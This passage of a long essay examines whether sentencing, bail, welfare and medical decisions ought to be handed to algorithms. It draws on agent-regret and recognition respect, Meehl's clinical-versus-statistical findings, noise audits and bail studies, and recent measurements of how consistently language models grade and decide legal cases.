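Williams's explanation was that moral conflicts do not disappear when someone resolves them correctly. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates this by comparing a conflict of beliefs with a conflict of desires. A man who believes he got married on a Friday drops that belief completely when he looks up the date and finds that it was a Saturday. But if he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York, and picks Aruba, he may still want New York after he gets to Aruba. Williams thought that moral conflicts are like conflicts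 of desires. The judge's reasons for keeping the family together were good, and they remain good even though stronger reasons outweighed them.

Philosophers disagree about what a person who feels agent-regret is thinking. Williams held that she thinks about how much better things would have been otherwise. *Reasons for Regret* argues that she thinks about how much better things would have been if *she* had acted otherwise. The judge can have only the first thought, because she believes that any other sentence she could have given would have been worse. If *Reasons for Regret* is right, her feeling may not strictly be agent-regret. But the paper also argues that a person who feels agent-regret accepts the act as her own, which is what matters for bearing a decision.

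The judge doesn't need to think she did wrong, either. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, observes that people can feel distress about having done what was right all things considered, and that we tend to find this distress appropriate. Some philosophers take this as evidence that a person can face a situation in which anything she does is wrong. Lane rejects that conclusion, as the title indicates, and Susienka's argument doesn't depend on it.

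Suppose a machine sentences the mother. The clerk who reads out the sentence may feel sorry for her, as a bystander would. The designers may regret building the system, and a minister may regret buying it. But none of them can think "I sent her to prison" as the judge could, because none of them ever considered her case.

The judge's feelings may help the mother if they lead the judge to do something, such as explaining the sentence to her directly or asking whether she can serve it near her children. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* considers a similar problem, how someone who has harmed another person by accident should respond to them without taking on blame, and draws ideas from tort law and restorative justice. If the judge feels everything Williams describes but does not show it, the benefit to the mother is harder to see, because she would not know what the judge felt.

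Susienka partly meets this difficulty by requiring someone who appreciates the stakes both to make the decision and to communicate it. But no court can order a judge to appreciate the stakes, and a judge sentencing her thirtieth defendant of the day may feel nothing. Susienka says that such decisions ought to move us, and that it reflects badly on us if they don't. A rule that a person must decide therefore ensures that the decision-maker could bear the weight of the decision, but cannot make her bear it.

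### What the deciders might lose

Susienka's second claim is about the people who hand decisions over. A judge who has to apply a law to someone in front of her keeps facing the question of whether the law is good. Susienka borrows the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's idea that, in a free society, every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. She mentions people who defied the US Fugitive Slave Act and juries that acquit against the law. A machine that applied the Act accurately would have sent people back to slavery without facing the question that troubled some of the people asked to enforce it.

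She also cites the philosopher John Dewey, who believed that democracies begin to fail when people feel their contribution makes no difference and so lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. If software makes the hard decisions, she expects people to become more detached from what is done in their name and less able to take the decisions back.

This is a prediction, and the article does not measure the effect. In some offices the effect could be the opposite. A court that automated its bail decisions might notice from a month's records that most of the people jailed under one rule were homeless, a pattern no single judge had seen enough cases to notice, but only if someone looked at the records and cared about what they found.

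### The case for lifting the burden

Danaher agrees that such decisions weigh on people, but thinks it is worth relieving them of some. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral duties or values conflict and any decision sacrifices something that still has a claim on the person deciding. For example, a physician may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. If she counts the years of life she might save, she could choose the younger. But the older patient is not interchangeable with anyone else, and she still has a duty to him even though she could not fulfil it. Danaher thinks choices like this are common wherever officials divide scarce money or care between people.

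He describes several ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that nothing was lost, which spares them distress but requires them to ignore the truth. They can make the choice and live with it, and risk guilt and unfair blame from people who would have chosen differently. Or they can get somebody else to choose, which relieves them but often just shifts the distress to someone else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that its users do not have to.

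As far as anyone can tell, machines do not suffer this distress, so letting them choose could reduce the total amount of it. Danaher argues that people get this benefit only if they stop searching for someone to hold responsible, which is why he welcomes some responsibility gaps. He limits the proposal to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think are reliable. Like Susienka, he worries that people who always delegate moral choices will lose the ability to make them, so he does not want people to delegate too often.

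The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating does not get rid of responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they seem just as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when no division of the budget would be. He compares it to two farmers who ask an arbitrator to settle their dispute over a field, and so do not have to work out the fair boundary themselves. But the farmers can still ask the arbitrator why he put the boundary where he did, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Danaher also argues that it is often unfair to expect anyone to take responsibility for a tragic choice.

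Using a machine can also make the burden heavier. The welfare agency had to choose a number for its cut-off, which forced it to face a trade-off that a caseworker might have made without noticing. Danaher concedes the point, but says that designers could deliberately leave some systems opaque, so that nobody sees exactly how they balance the competing claims. This seems the least attractive part of his proposal. The family of a patient who did not get a ventilator would not learn who chose or why, and a hospital that had bought too few could call the result a tragedy. He recognises the danger of such excuses and wants open discussion before anyone delegates a decision to a machine, but it would be difficult to discuss a trade-off openly and then hide it.

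Danaher and Susienka largely agree about what a machine would take away, but he is mostly concerned with how choosing affects the physician, while she is mostly concerned with what the physician owes the patient. A patient might say that if a decision goes against him, somebody should at least have had to face making it. Danaher could answer, it seems correctly, that nobody has a right to another person's distress. But a physician can tell a family "I made this decision, and these were my reasons" without letting it ruin her life, especially if her colleagues support her. A reason to spare her distress is therefore not automatically a reason to excuse her from that conversation.

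Many high-stakes decisions are not tragic in his sense. There is usually a correct answer to whether a claimant still qualifies for disability benefit, for example. If the agency gets it wrong, the claimant is the victim of an ordinary mistake and will reasonably want to know who made it.

### Less evil or more agency

*Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (2023), by the philosopher Andrea Berber, relates automation to the theological problem of why a good and all-powerful God allows evil. One traditional answer is that God could have prevented evil only by denying people free will, which is valuable enough to justify the evil they do with it. Berber suggests that people may soon face a similar choice. If machines made high-stakes decisions with far fewer errors than humans, following them would reduce harm, but people would no longer act as moral agents in those matters.

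She does not say which world is better. She thinks people could choose differently in different fields, accepting automation where it might save hundreds of lives and perhaps refusing it where the only gain is money. She also points out that citizens already give up some agency by letting courts settle their disputes instead of taking revenge. But because those courts have human judges, the precedent shows only that people will accept another person's decision, not whether they should accept one that no person has made.

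Berber's comparison has a further difficulty. In the theological story, everyone receives free will and is exposed to what others do with it. In a courtroom, the judge exercises the agency, but the defendant goes to jail if she exercises it badly, so whether her agency is worth that risk is partly for him to decide.

### The price for 1,000 defendants

Suppose 1,000 defendants are waiting to hear whether they must stay in jail until trial. Human judges would jail 100 people who should be released under the law, a machine would jail 60, and neither would make any other mistakes. If the machine's 60 are all among the judges' 100, then leaving the decisions to the judges would put 40 people in jail only because a person decided.

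A judge could tell one of the 40 that she listened to him and takes responsibility for jailing him. He might reply that he would rather have been released. He could also argue that if recognition respect means giving him proper weight as a person, it must include caring whether he is jailed needlessly. The officials knew of a method that made fewer mistakes and rejected it to protect his dignity, without asking him.

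Susienka could answer that the machine would deny recognition to all 1,000, including the 60 it jailed wrongly. On her view, then, using the judges would give all 1,000 people recognition but wrongly jail 40 more of them, or one in every 25. She doesn't say how many people must be recognised to justify one extra wrongful jailing, and it is hard to see how anyone could determine that number. A defendant who didn't know how his case would turn out would face a 10 percent chance of wrongful jail with the judges and 6 percent with the machine. Many people would presumably choose the machine. If the judges got 900 cases right and the machine 901, a lot of them might prefer the judges.

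The real numbers would probably be messier, because a machine and a judge tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 30 people would be wrongly jailed under both. Then another 70 would be wrongly jailed only under the judges, and another 30 only under the machine. The machine still wrongly jails 40 fewer people in total, but 30 people can now say that a human being would have let them go. These 30 might well be angrier than the 70, and a court that switched to the machine would have to be able to explain the switch to them.

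Susienka's position holds up better against all this if we read it as a weaker claim. According to the abstract on the journal's website, a non-human decision would sometimes "itself be an injustice", even if experts agreed with it. If that applied here, the machine would be doing an injustice to the 40 people it correctly sent home, which they would find puzzling. In the article, she writes more cautiously of a risk to dignity, and accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option all things considered. On that view, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of recognition, which is much easier to defend to the 40.

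She would also let people have an AI judge if they want one, and mentions those who have experienced biased treatment in the courts. Giving every defendant the choice would go a long way towards answering the 40, since nobody would be made worse off for the sake of a form of respect he had not asked for. But it would not protect what her second claim is about, because all 1,000 might choose the AI and leave the human judges with no cases.

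A court could reserve some cases to keep its judges in practice. If judges decided 200 of the 1,000 cases and the machine decided the rest, with the same error rates as before, the judges would wrongly jail 20 people and the machine 48. That makes 68, compared with 60 if the machine decided every case. Keeping judges and the public in the habit of deciding might be good for society, but it would be awkward to call it respect for the eight additional people wrongly jailed as a result.

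### A person who hears and a machine that decides

Perhaps the court could use both, with the machine determining the result and a person hearing each defendant and explaining the outcome to him. The 40 would go home, and all 1,000 defendants would have met someone who took them seriously.

Susienka doubts that this is enough, because someone who only reports a machine's output has not adopted the decision as their own. Letting that person override the machine may not help much, because they will be under pressure to conform and may end up as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely control. Susienka also thinks the arrangement distances decision-makers further from the people affected, which weakens their sense of responsibility even if someone takes the blame.

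She is surely right about the version in which nothing the defendant says can affect the result. He explains that his mother is dying and that he is her only carer. The officer listens kindly, then reads out the decision the machine made before he came in. The court could improve on this by having the officer record what he says and enter it into the machine before the decision is made. His words might then affect the result, and the officer would be responsible for recording them fairly. But if he asked the officer why she was doing this to him, she could still only answer that she was not the one doing it.

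Even without software, a judge is sometimes in much the same position, as when a mandatory sentencing law requires her to impose a term she thinks is too long. Susienka's argument seems to count against those laws too, and Susienka might well be happy to accept that.

Susienka objects to people who report a machine's conclusion without endorsing it, so her objection is weaker against a judge who adopts the machine's answer as her own. People often take responsibility for decisions that rest on something they cannot check. A surgeon who operates because of a laboratory result has not looked at the sample herself, but she can say "I decided to operate", and she can feel agent-regret if the patient dies. A judge could hear the defendant, learn how often the machine is right about cases like his, look for a reason to depart from its answer, find none and sign the order. But judges might stop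 doing this properly once they discovered that it is quicker just to sign, and philosophy alone cannot settle whether they would.

Endorsing a result means little unless the judge may also refuse it, and her refusals will affect the number of mistakes. Suppose she departs from the machine in 50 of the 1,000 cases, correcting 20 of its mistakes and making 30 new ones. The court then decides 930 cases correctly, compared with 940 for the machine alone and 900 for the judges alone, and a person bears responsibility for every decision. If her new mistakes outnumbered her corrections by 40, the court would do no better than the judges alone.

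## The evidence that automated judgment is more consistent

Before there were computers, researchers were already describing people like the hypothetical judge who departs from the machine 50 times and adds more mistakes than she removes. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on about 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each, such as age, offence and earlier convictions, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

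Prison psychiatrists had made predictions about the same prisoners. Grove and Meehl (1996) say in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at picking out people who would succeed on parole and much worse at picking out those who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every prisoner.

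### Meehl's comparison

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies of this kind in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person looks over the information and forms a view in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula or table combines the information, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Meehl found about 20 comparisons, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. (He originally scored one of them for the experts, but a later critic found a statistical error in it.)

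The experts had all the facts that went into the formula, and often more. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students, and their predictions were compared with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of these, as well as a personality inventory, notes from an earlier interviewer, an eight-page form about the student's hobbies and home, and a meeting with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were worse at predicting men's.

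Another study compared two ways of predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A scale that added up 30 ratings correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52 percent. The scale only combined what people had observed. Many of the 30 ratings were clinical impressions, and some were quite vague.

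In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, repeated Meehl's comparison with 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including diagnosis, parole violation and success in training. Mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. By the tally in Grove and Meehl's article, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly a draw, and 8 favoured the experts. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The researchers had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. More experience or training made little difference.

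Grove and Meehl would count ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. Someone who agrees with Susienka could count them in the person's favor. In 72 of the 136 studies, having a person make the prediction out of her kind of respect would have lost little or no accuracy. In the other 64, it would have made the predictions noticeably less accurate, and nobody has found a way to tell beforehand which kind of task one is facing.

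### Why the formula tends to win

Recht thinks the result is close to true by definition once people agree to score predictions on average. Suppose 100 claimants have identical files and 70 of them have recovered. Anyone working only from the files has no basis for telling the 100 apart. Score each prediction by the square of its distance from the truth, counting recovery as 1 and continued illness as 0, so that lower scores are better. If *q* is the share who have recovered and *p* is the prediction, the average score is

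*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Predicting 0.7 for everyone scores 0.21. Now take a caseworker who predicts 0.9 on her good days and 0.5 on her bad ones. Her predictions also average 0.7, but she scores 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance by which she strays from her own average. She pays that penalty only for being inconsistent.

She could do better than the table if she knew something that was not in the file. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. The table still gives 90 percent, but anyone who has seen the plaster cast knows that is too high. The woman in intensive care is the same kind of exception for the agency. Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but he ended his book by writing that "always the actuary will have the final word".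 He wanted to count how often people were right when they said that a case was different, and to ignore them if they did worse than the table.

The counsellors' interviews gave them every chance to find exceptional facts that would justify overriding a formula, but they still did no better than a two-line equation. This suggests that people also see exceptions where there are none, and that these mistakes reduce accuracy about as much as finding real exceptions improves it.

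Meehl did not want to abolish clinicians, and Recht limits the result to decisions with a short list of possible outcomes, data that a machine can read, and agreement to judge by averages. Deciding whether a claimant has recovered fits those conditions fairly well, but choosing the sentence a defendant deserves does not, because no later event shows that four years was the right answer. Formulas also become less accurate as the population changes, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years.

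Not every commercial formula outperforms people. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin judges are allowed to consult, uses more than 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience at the task. COMPAS could still be more consistent than those workers.

### One case, many judges

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing what happened afterwards. One can give the same file to several people and compare their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" for unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases and "bias" for the average error in one direction.

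In one of their audits, executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent of the pair's average, roughly the gap between quotes of $800 and $1,400. For claims adjusters, it was 43 percent. The company had gone years without noticing, presumably because two underwriters rarely price the same risk.

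The book also recounts older studies of American federal judges. In 1974, 50 judges read identical reports on defendants and proposed sentences. The proposed sentences ranged from one to ten years for one heroin dealer, and from five to 18 years for one bank robber. In a 1981 study, 208 judges considered 16 hypothetical cases and all agreed on whether to send the defendant to prison in only three of them. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

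These judges worked alone and on paper, with no lawyers arguing and no real defendant to sentence. A real hearing might make them agree more, or it might give them more to disagree about. Sentencing law has also changed. Congress set up federal guidelines in the 1980s, partly because of such disparities, and the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

More recent work suggests that the problem remains. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* describes a study of 26 appellate judges who later joined the Supreme Court. The study ranked the judges by how Republican or Democratic their earlier opinions were in the precedents they cited and the phrases they used. Moving from the most Democratic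 to the most Republican judge was associated with a 32-point rise in the chance of a conservative vote when the ranking used precedents, and a 23-point rise when it used phrases.

*Noise* separates three sources of variation in judgment. Some judges are harsher than others overall. Judges also differ in which offenses they treat most harshly, such as fraud or drug crimes. And the same judge may decide similar cases differently depending on mood, fatigue or the previous case. A formula removes all three sources at once, whereas training or guidelines have to work on each judge separately.

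The most famous evidence that individual judges are inconsistent is also the weakest. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues studied about 1,100 rulings by Israeli parole boards and found that the boards granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 percent again after a meal break. People often cite the study as proof that hunger sways judges. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that, because favourable rulings take longer, much of the pattern could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break. Hunger may have some effect, but one that large is hard to believe, and the argument for automation doesn't depend on it.

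### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested software against judges in New York City. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. The study used records of about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. The judges released about 74 percent of them, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date.

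The researchers trained a program on some of these cases, using facts such as the charge, age and earlier record, and then had it rank other defendants by risk. Judges had released almost half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed court. In the simulation, using the program's ranking to decide whom to jail cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more missed court dates. The simulation had the program make the decisions, so it doesn't show how judges would use a risk score that they were free to ignore.

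A figure like 41.9 percent would change thousands of lives, but it is hard to verify because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* names this difficulty. The records contain outcomes only for the people whom judges chose to release, and those people are not a random sample. Judges may have seen something in the jailed defendants that the file does not mention, so a jailed man and a released man could have identical records even though the jailed man is more dangerous. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that software trained on such records inherits the problem.

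Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges to avoid some of the guesswork about what jailed defendants would have done if released. In a small invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of his. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so the two groups of defendants should be alike. The program chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. All of these defendants were released, so their outcomes are on record. If fewer of the program's 80 missed court, the program chose its extra ten better than the strict judge did.

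That comparison can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did. To simulate releasing people whom the judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They still found gains under more pessimistic assumptions, but the headline percentages depend partly on estimated outcomes.

Another of their results bears more directly on noise. They trained a second program to predict what the judges would do, without regard to who came back to court. Its decisions were better than those of the judges it imitated. The program could only reproduce the judges' usual pattern, so it left out whatever made them depart from that pattern in a particular case, such as a mood or the defendant's appearance. If those departures had mostly reflected good private information, the program would have done worse than the judges.

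A defender of the judges could reply that they had other aims. A judge who released a risky defendant because he had a baby at home may have accepted the risk, but the study would count her decision as an error if he then missed court. Recht makes a similar point about doctors and trial judges, who often consider benefits that no score includes. The reply is partly persuasive, but it probably doesn't explain why judges released so many of the very riskiest defendants.

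The welfare agency faces a version of the selective-labels problem. When it stops a payment, it learns that the claimant still qualified only if she appeals or somebody investigates. In the earlier example, 200 of the 600 wrongly treated claimants appealed. An agency that counted only successful appeals would think its software made 200 mistakes, and could cut that count to 50 by making appeals more difficult. To learn about the other 400, it would have to have someone properly investigate a random sample of stopped payments.

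### Adding up bias and noise

Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in one formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

This follows from algebra. Each error equals *b* + *d*, where *b* is the average error and *d* is the difference between this error and the average. Its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Averaged over many decisions, the middle term disappears because the *d*s average zero. That leaves *b*², which is the bias squared, plus the average of *d*², which is the noise squared.

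Suppose the agency scores how far each claimant's condition limits their work, from 0 to 100, and the score sets the payment. Its reviewers score claimants 2 points too low on average, with noise of 10 points, so their mean squared error is 4 + 100 = 104. A machine that scores everybody 6 points too low, with no noise, has a mean squared error of 36. The machine has three times the reviewers' bias but only about a third of their total error. An agency that looked only at bias would choose the worse option, which is the main practical lesson of *Noise*.

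The agency could also have four reviewers score each claimant independently and average their scores. The bias would stay at 2, but the noise squared would fall to a quarter, so the error would be 4 + 25 = 29. That is lower than the machine's error, which would stay at 36 even if the agency ran it four times. Four reviewers cost four times as much as one, and they must not discuss the case before scoring it, because their errors would then no longer be independent.

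Squaring means that one error of 20 points counts as much as four errors of 10. Whether that weighting is right depends on how losing points affects people. Even if the agency accepts it, a single average doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose the machine is exactly right for nine claimants in ten and 19 points too low for the tenth. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 361, or about 36, the same as before. But for a claimant in that tenth, the squared error is 361, compared with an expected 104 from the reviewers.

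The usual checks could easily miss the error in her score. Averaged over all claimants, the machine is now only 1.9 points too low, so it would look slightly better in a report on overall bias than the reviewers, whose bias is 2 points. In the formula, the rest of its error would appear as noise, although the machine gives each claimant the same score every time. The agency would find the problem only by checking groups separately, and it would have to guess which group to check. The affected tenth might be people with a rare illness, or everyone whose records come from a hospital that formats its letters unusually.

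### The same mistake twice

A claimant whom a human reviewer has scored 19 points too low has a decent chance on appeal, because the next reviewer's score will be only about 2 points too low on average and may well be too high. If an automated system made the same error and her appeal goes back to that system, it will score her 19 points too low again. The agency's letter will say that it reconsidered her case, but nobody will have reheard it in any useful sense.

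Suppose all 600 claimants affected by the agency's mistakes appealed to people who get one case in ten wrong, and whose errors were unrelated to the model's. About 60 would lose again. If the same model decided the appeals from the same files, all 600 would lose again. Real appeal officers would probably leave more than 60 mistakes uncorrected, since a file that led the model to a wrong decision may mislead a person too.

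The same thing happens across institutions. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, only one good applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If the banks all buy the same model and feed it the same data, one in ten is refused by all five. Each bank's error rate is unchanged, so no bank could detect the difference from its own records. But some people who could previously have borrowed by trying a second bank now cannot borrow at all.

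People share errors as well. Judges attend the same law schools, and caseworkers pick up the same prejudices from the same manager. Having all the mistakes in one system also has an advantage, because once someone finds the fault, a single correction can repair every future decision, which is impossible with 208 judges. But someone has to find the fault first, and varied decisions make that easier. If nine offices pay a certain kind of claimant and the tenth does not, somebody may ask why, whereas if all ten refuse, the refusals look like the rule.

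### How often language models repeat themselves

A formula like Burgess's has no noise, because a case with 16 favourable factors always scores 16. But language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Much of the case that machines are consistent rests on studies of formulas, and it doesn't carry over to language models without new measurements.

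Many recent papers measure the consistency of automated judgment, but their term "LLM judge" can mislead. It nearly always means a large language model (LLM) that grades text, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have given models a court case to decide, but none of the studies below involves a defendant.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available models grade the same texts three times under the same settings. They measured each model's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to an article, they scored 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. On a harder task, comparing chatbot conversations, the best of the three gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases.

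In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. Many pairs got the same verdict almost every time, while the verdicts on a few split almost evenly. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs in which the two answers were similar in quality, which makes this a severe test. The trials also shuffled which answer came first, and one of the models tended to pick the first answer, so part of the variation probably came from the order and not from chance.

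In Yagubyan's study, turning off the random choice of words cut the variation to 2.8 percent for one model and 7.9 percent for the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that doing this brought the models no closer to human graders, whereas taking the majority of three runs helped a little. That fits the formula for squared error, because averaging several runs removes some of the noise, while turning off the randomness makes the model repeat one draw, whether or not it is accurate.

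Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same case, its answers would depend on which model was chosen and how its instructions were worded, which few people would think of as part of the decision. Yagubyan's two models preferred the same answer in 76 percent of the pairs. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, roughly from "impartial judge" to "fair and unbiased evaluator", altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. An agency could give claimants consistent answers by fixing the model and the wording, but a claimant might reasonably ask why her income should depend on which phrase somebody chose.

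These models were small or already dated when the papers appeared. Newer ones may be more consistent, but that would not necessarily help. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a test in which two small models that run on an ordinary computer each scored 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100. One model gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3 percent. Nine people who also scored the answers agreed closely with one another, but the models' scores correlated only weakly with theirs (0.275 and 0.340) and were too high by an average of 23 and 9.5 points. Like the invented machine, these models had bias and almost no noise, but their bias was much worse. For the more consistent model, bias alone adds about 530 to the mean squared error.

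### Agreement on human-rights cases

Researchers call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tried to assess the two separately, using much stronger models and recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case, wrote a legal assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students and three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, then graded the assessments against the court's own reasoning.

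The three models agreed with one another at 0.41 on how thoroughly each step of the argument had been carried out, measured on a scale like Haldar and Hockenmaier's, while the three students agreed at 0.09. The models were the more consistent graders, but each model's grades correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. The models seem to share a way of grading that differs from the students', and Raina and colleagues warn that relying on them could entrench a common bias "under a veneer of consensus".

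The contrast is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 out of 5, and were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time. When almost all grades are high, this kind of statistic can be low even if graders mostly agree. The narrow range of grades also makes the students' average an unreliable standard, which would lower anyone's correlation with it. And when grading how concise the writing was, the models agreed with one another at only 0.08, no better than the students. The study therefore doesn't establish that models generally agree more than people do, but it does show that three models from three companies can agree with one another without agreeing with the people they were meant to stand in for. That is a reason not to treat review by a second model as an independent appeal.

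GPT-5.4's predictions matched the court's ruling in 77 to 82 percent of the cases, depending on its instructions. The court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been right 77 percent of the time. That program would have been perfectly consistent, but wrong in all five cases where the court found no violation.

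## Whether consistent decisions are just decisions

A program that finds a violation in every case is consistent only because it ignores the facts and the law. It is harder to evaluate a program that reads both and follows the law every time. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, have twice compared language models with American federal judges, using cases that other researchers had already given to the judges.

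### The war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide whether a war-crimes conviction should stand, using a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. Some versions included a weak precedent for upholding the conviction, and others a weak precedent for overturning it. The researchers also invented two defendants, who differed in nationality, biography and attitude, according to Bownds (2017), in *Decision-making*. Each judge saw only one version.

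The rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. If the 45 percent means percentage points, and about half the judges saw each defendant, roughly seven judges account for the gap.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges from the earlier experiment. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, while the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Mousicos (2025), on the news site Tech.co, reports that the model followed the law over 90 percent of the time and the students followed precedent 85 percent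 of the time, but gives no comparable figure for the judges.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that another model drafted and they edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They called it a formalist, meaning that it decided by the stated legal rule alone.

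The precedent was deliberately weak, so a judge who gives it little weight may be reading it correctly, and a model that follows it almost every time may be giving it too much. This makes the judges' indifference to the precedent easier to defend than their response to the defendant.

### The car accident

The second experiment, in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), used a much drier question. It gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a hypothetical car accident case. Each judge was assigned to a court in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which lawyers call a choice-of-law question. The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident and the parties' shared home state, and which party deserved more sympathy.

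One version of the question called for a rule, under which the law of the place where the accident happened applies. The other called for a standard, under which the judge looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The standard leaves the judge more discretion because she has to weigh several connections, such as where the parties live, while the rule requires her to know little more than where the accident happened.

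In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 and reported that it made no errors under either the rule or the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also always followed the law, although some other models did not. Press accounts say 52 percent of the judges were correct, which would be about 32 of the 61.

"Correct" here has a particular meaning. Posner and Saran took over Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error, which is a departure from the law, and warned that a departure might not be true lawlessness. A judge applying a standard might be using discretion that the standard gives her. (Klerman and Spamann's paper was also public well before GPT-5, so the model may have met the experiment in training.)

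The judges were not necessarily guessing, though their score looks terrible given that guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time. In a 2021 version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many of the judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If every judge had always picked the state without a cap, and the law pointed to that state in half the cases, they would have scored 50 percent despite being perfectly consistent with one another, because they would have been applying a different principle from the one the researchers were scoring.

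The real judges were not that uniform. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary of the study published by Lutzi (2023), Spamann and Klerman report some bias towards plaintiffs. They also report that judges who should have applied the standard tended to apply the older rule about the place of the accident. That tendency looks more like a legal mistake than a considered preference for compensating victims.

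GPT-5's perfect score and the judges' poor one are weak evidence about mercy, because choice of law is technical, nobody in the case was facing prison, and the judges showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic party. That last result also slightly weakens the first experiment, because it comes from a preregistered study with twice as many judges that looked for an effect of sympathy and found none. Perhaps sympathy matters more when the defendant may be a war criminal, but anyone who praises or condemns judges for their mercy is still relying mainly on the first, smaller study.

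### Bias or equity

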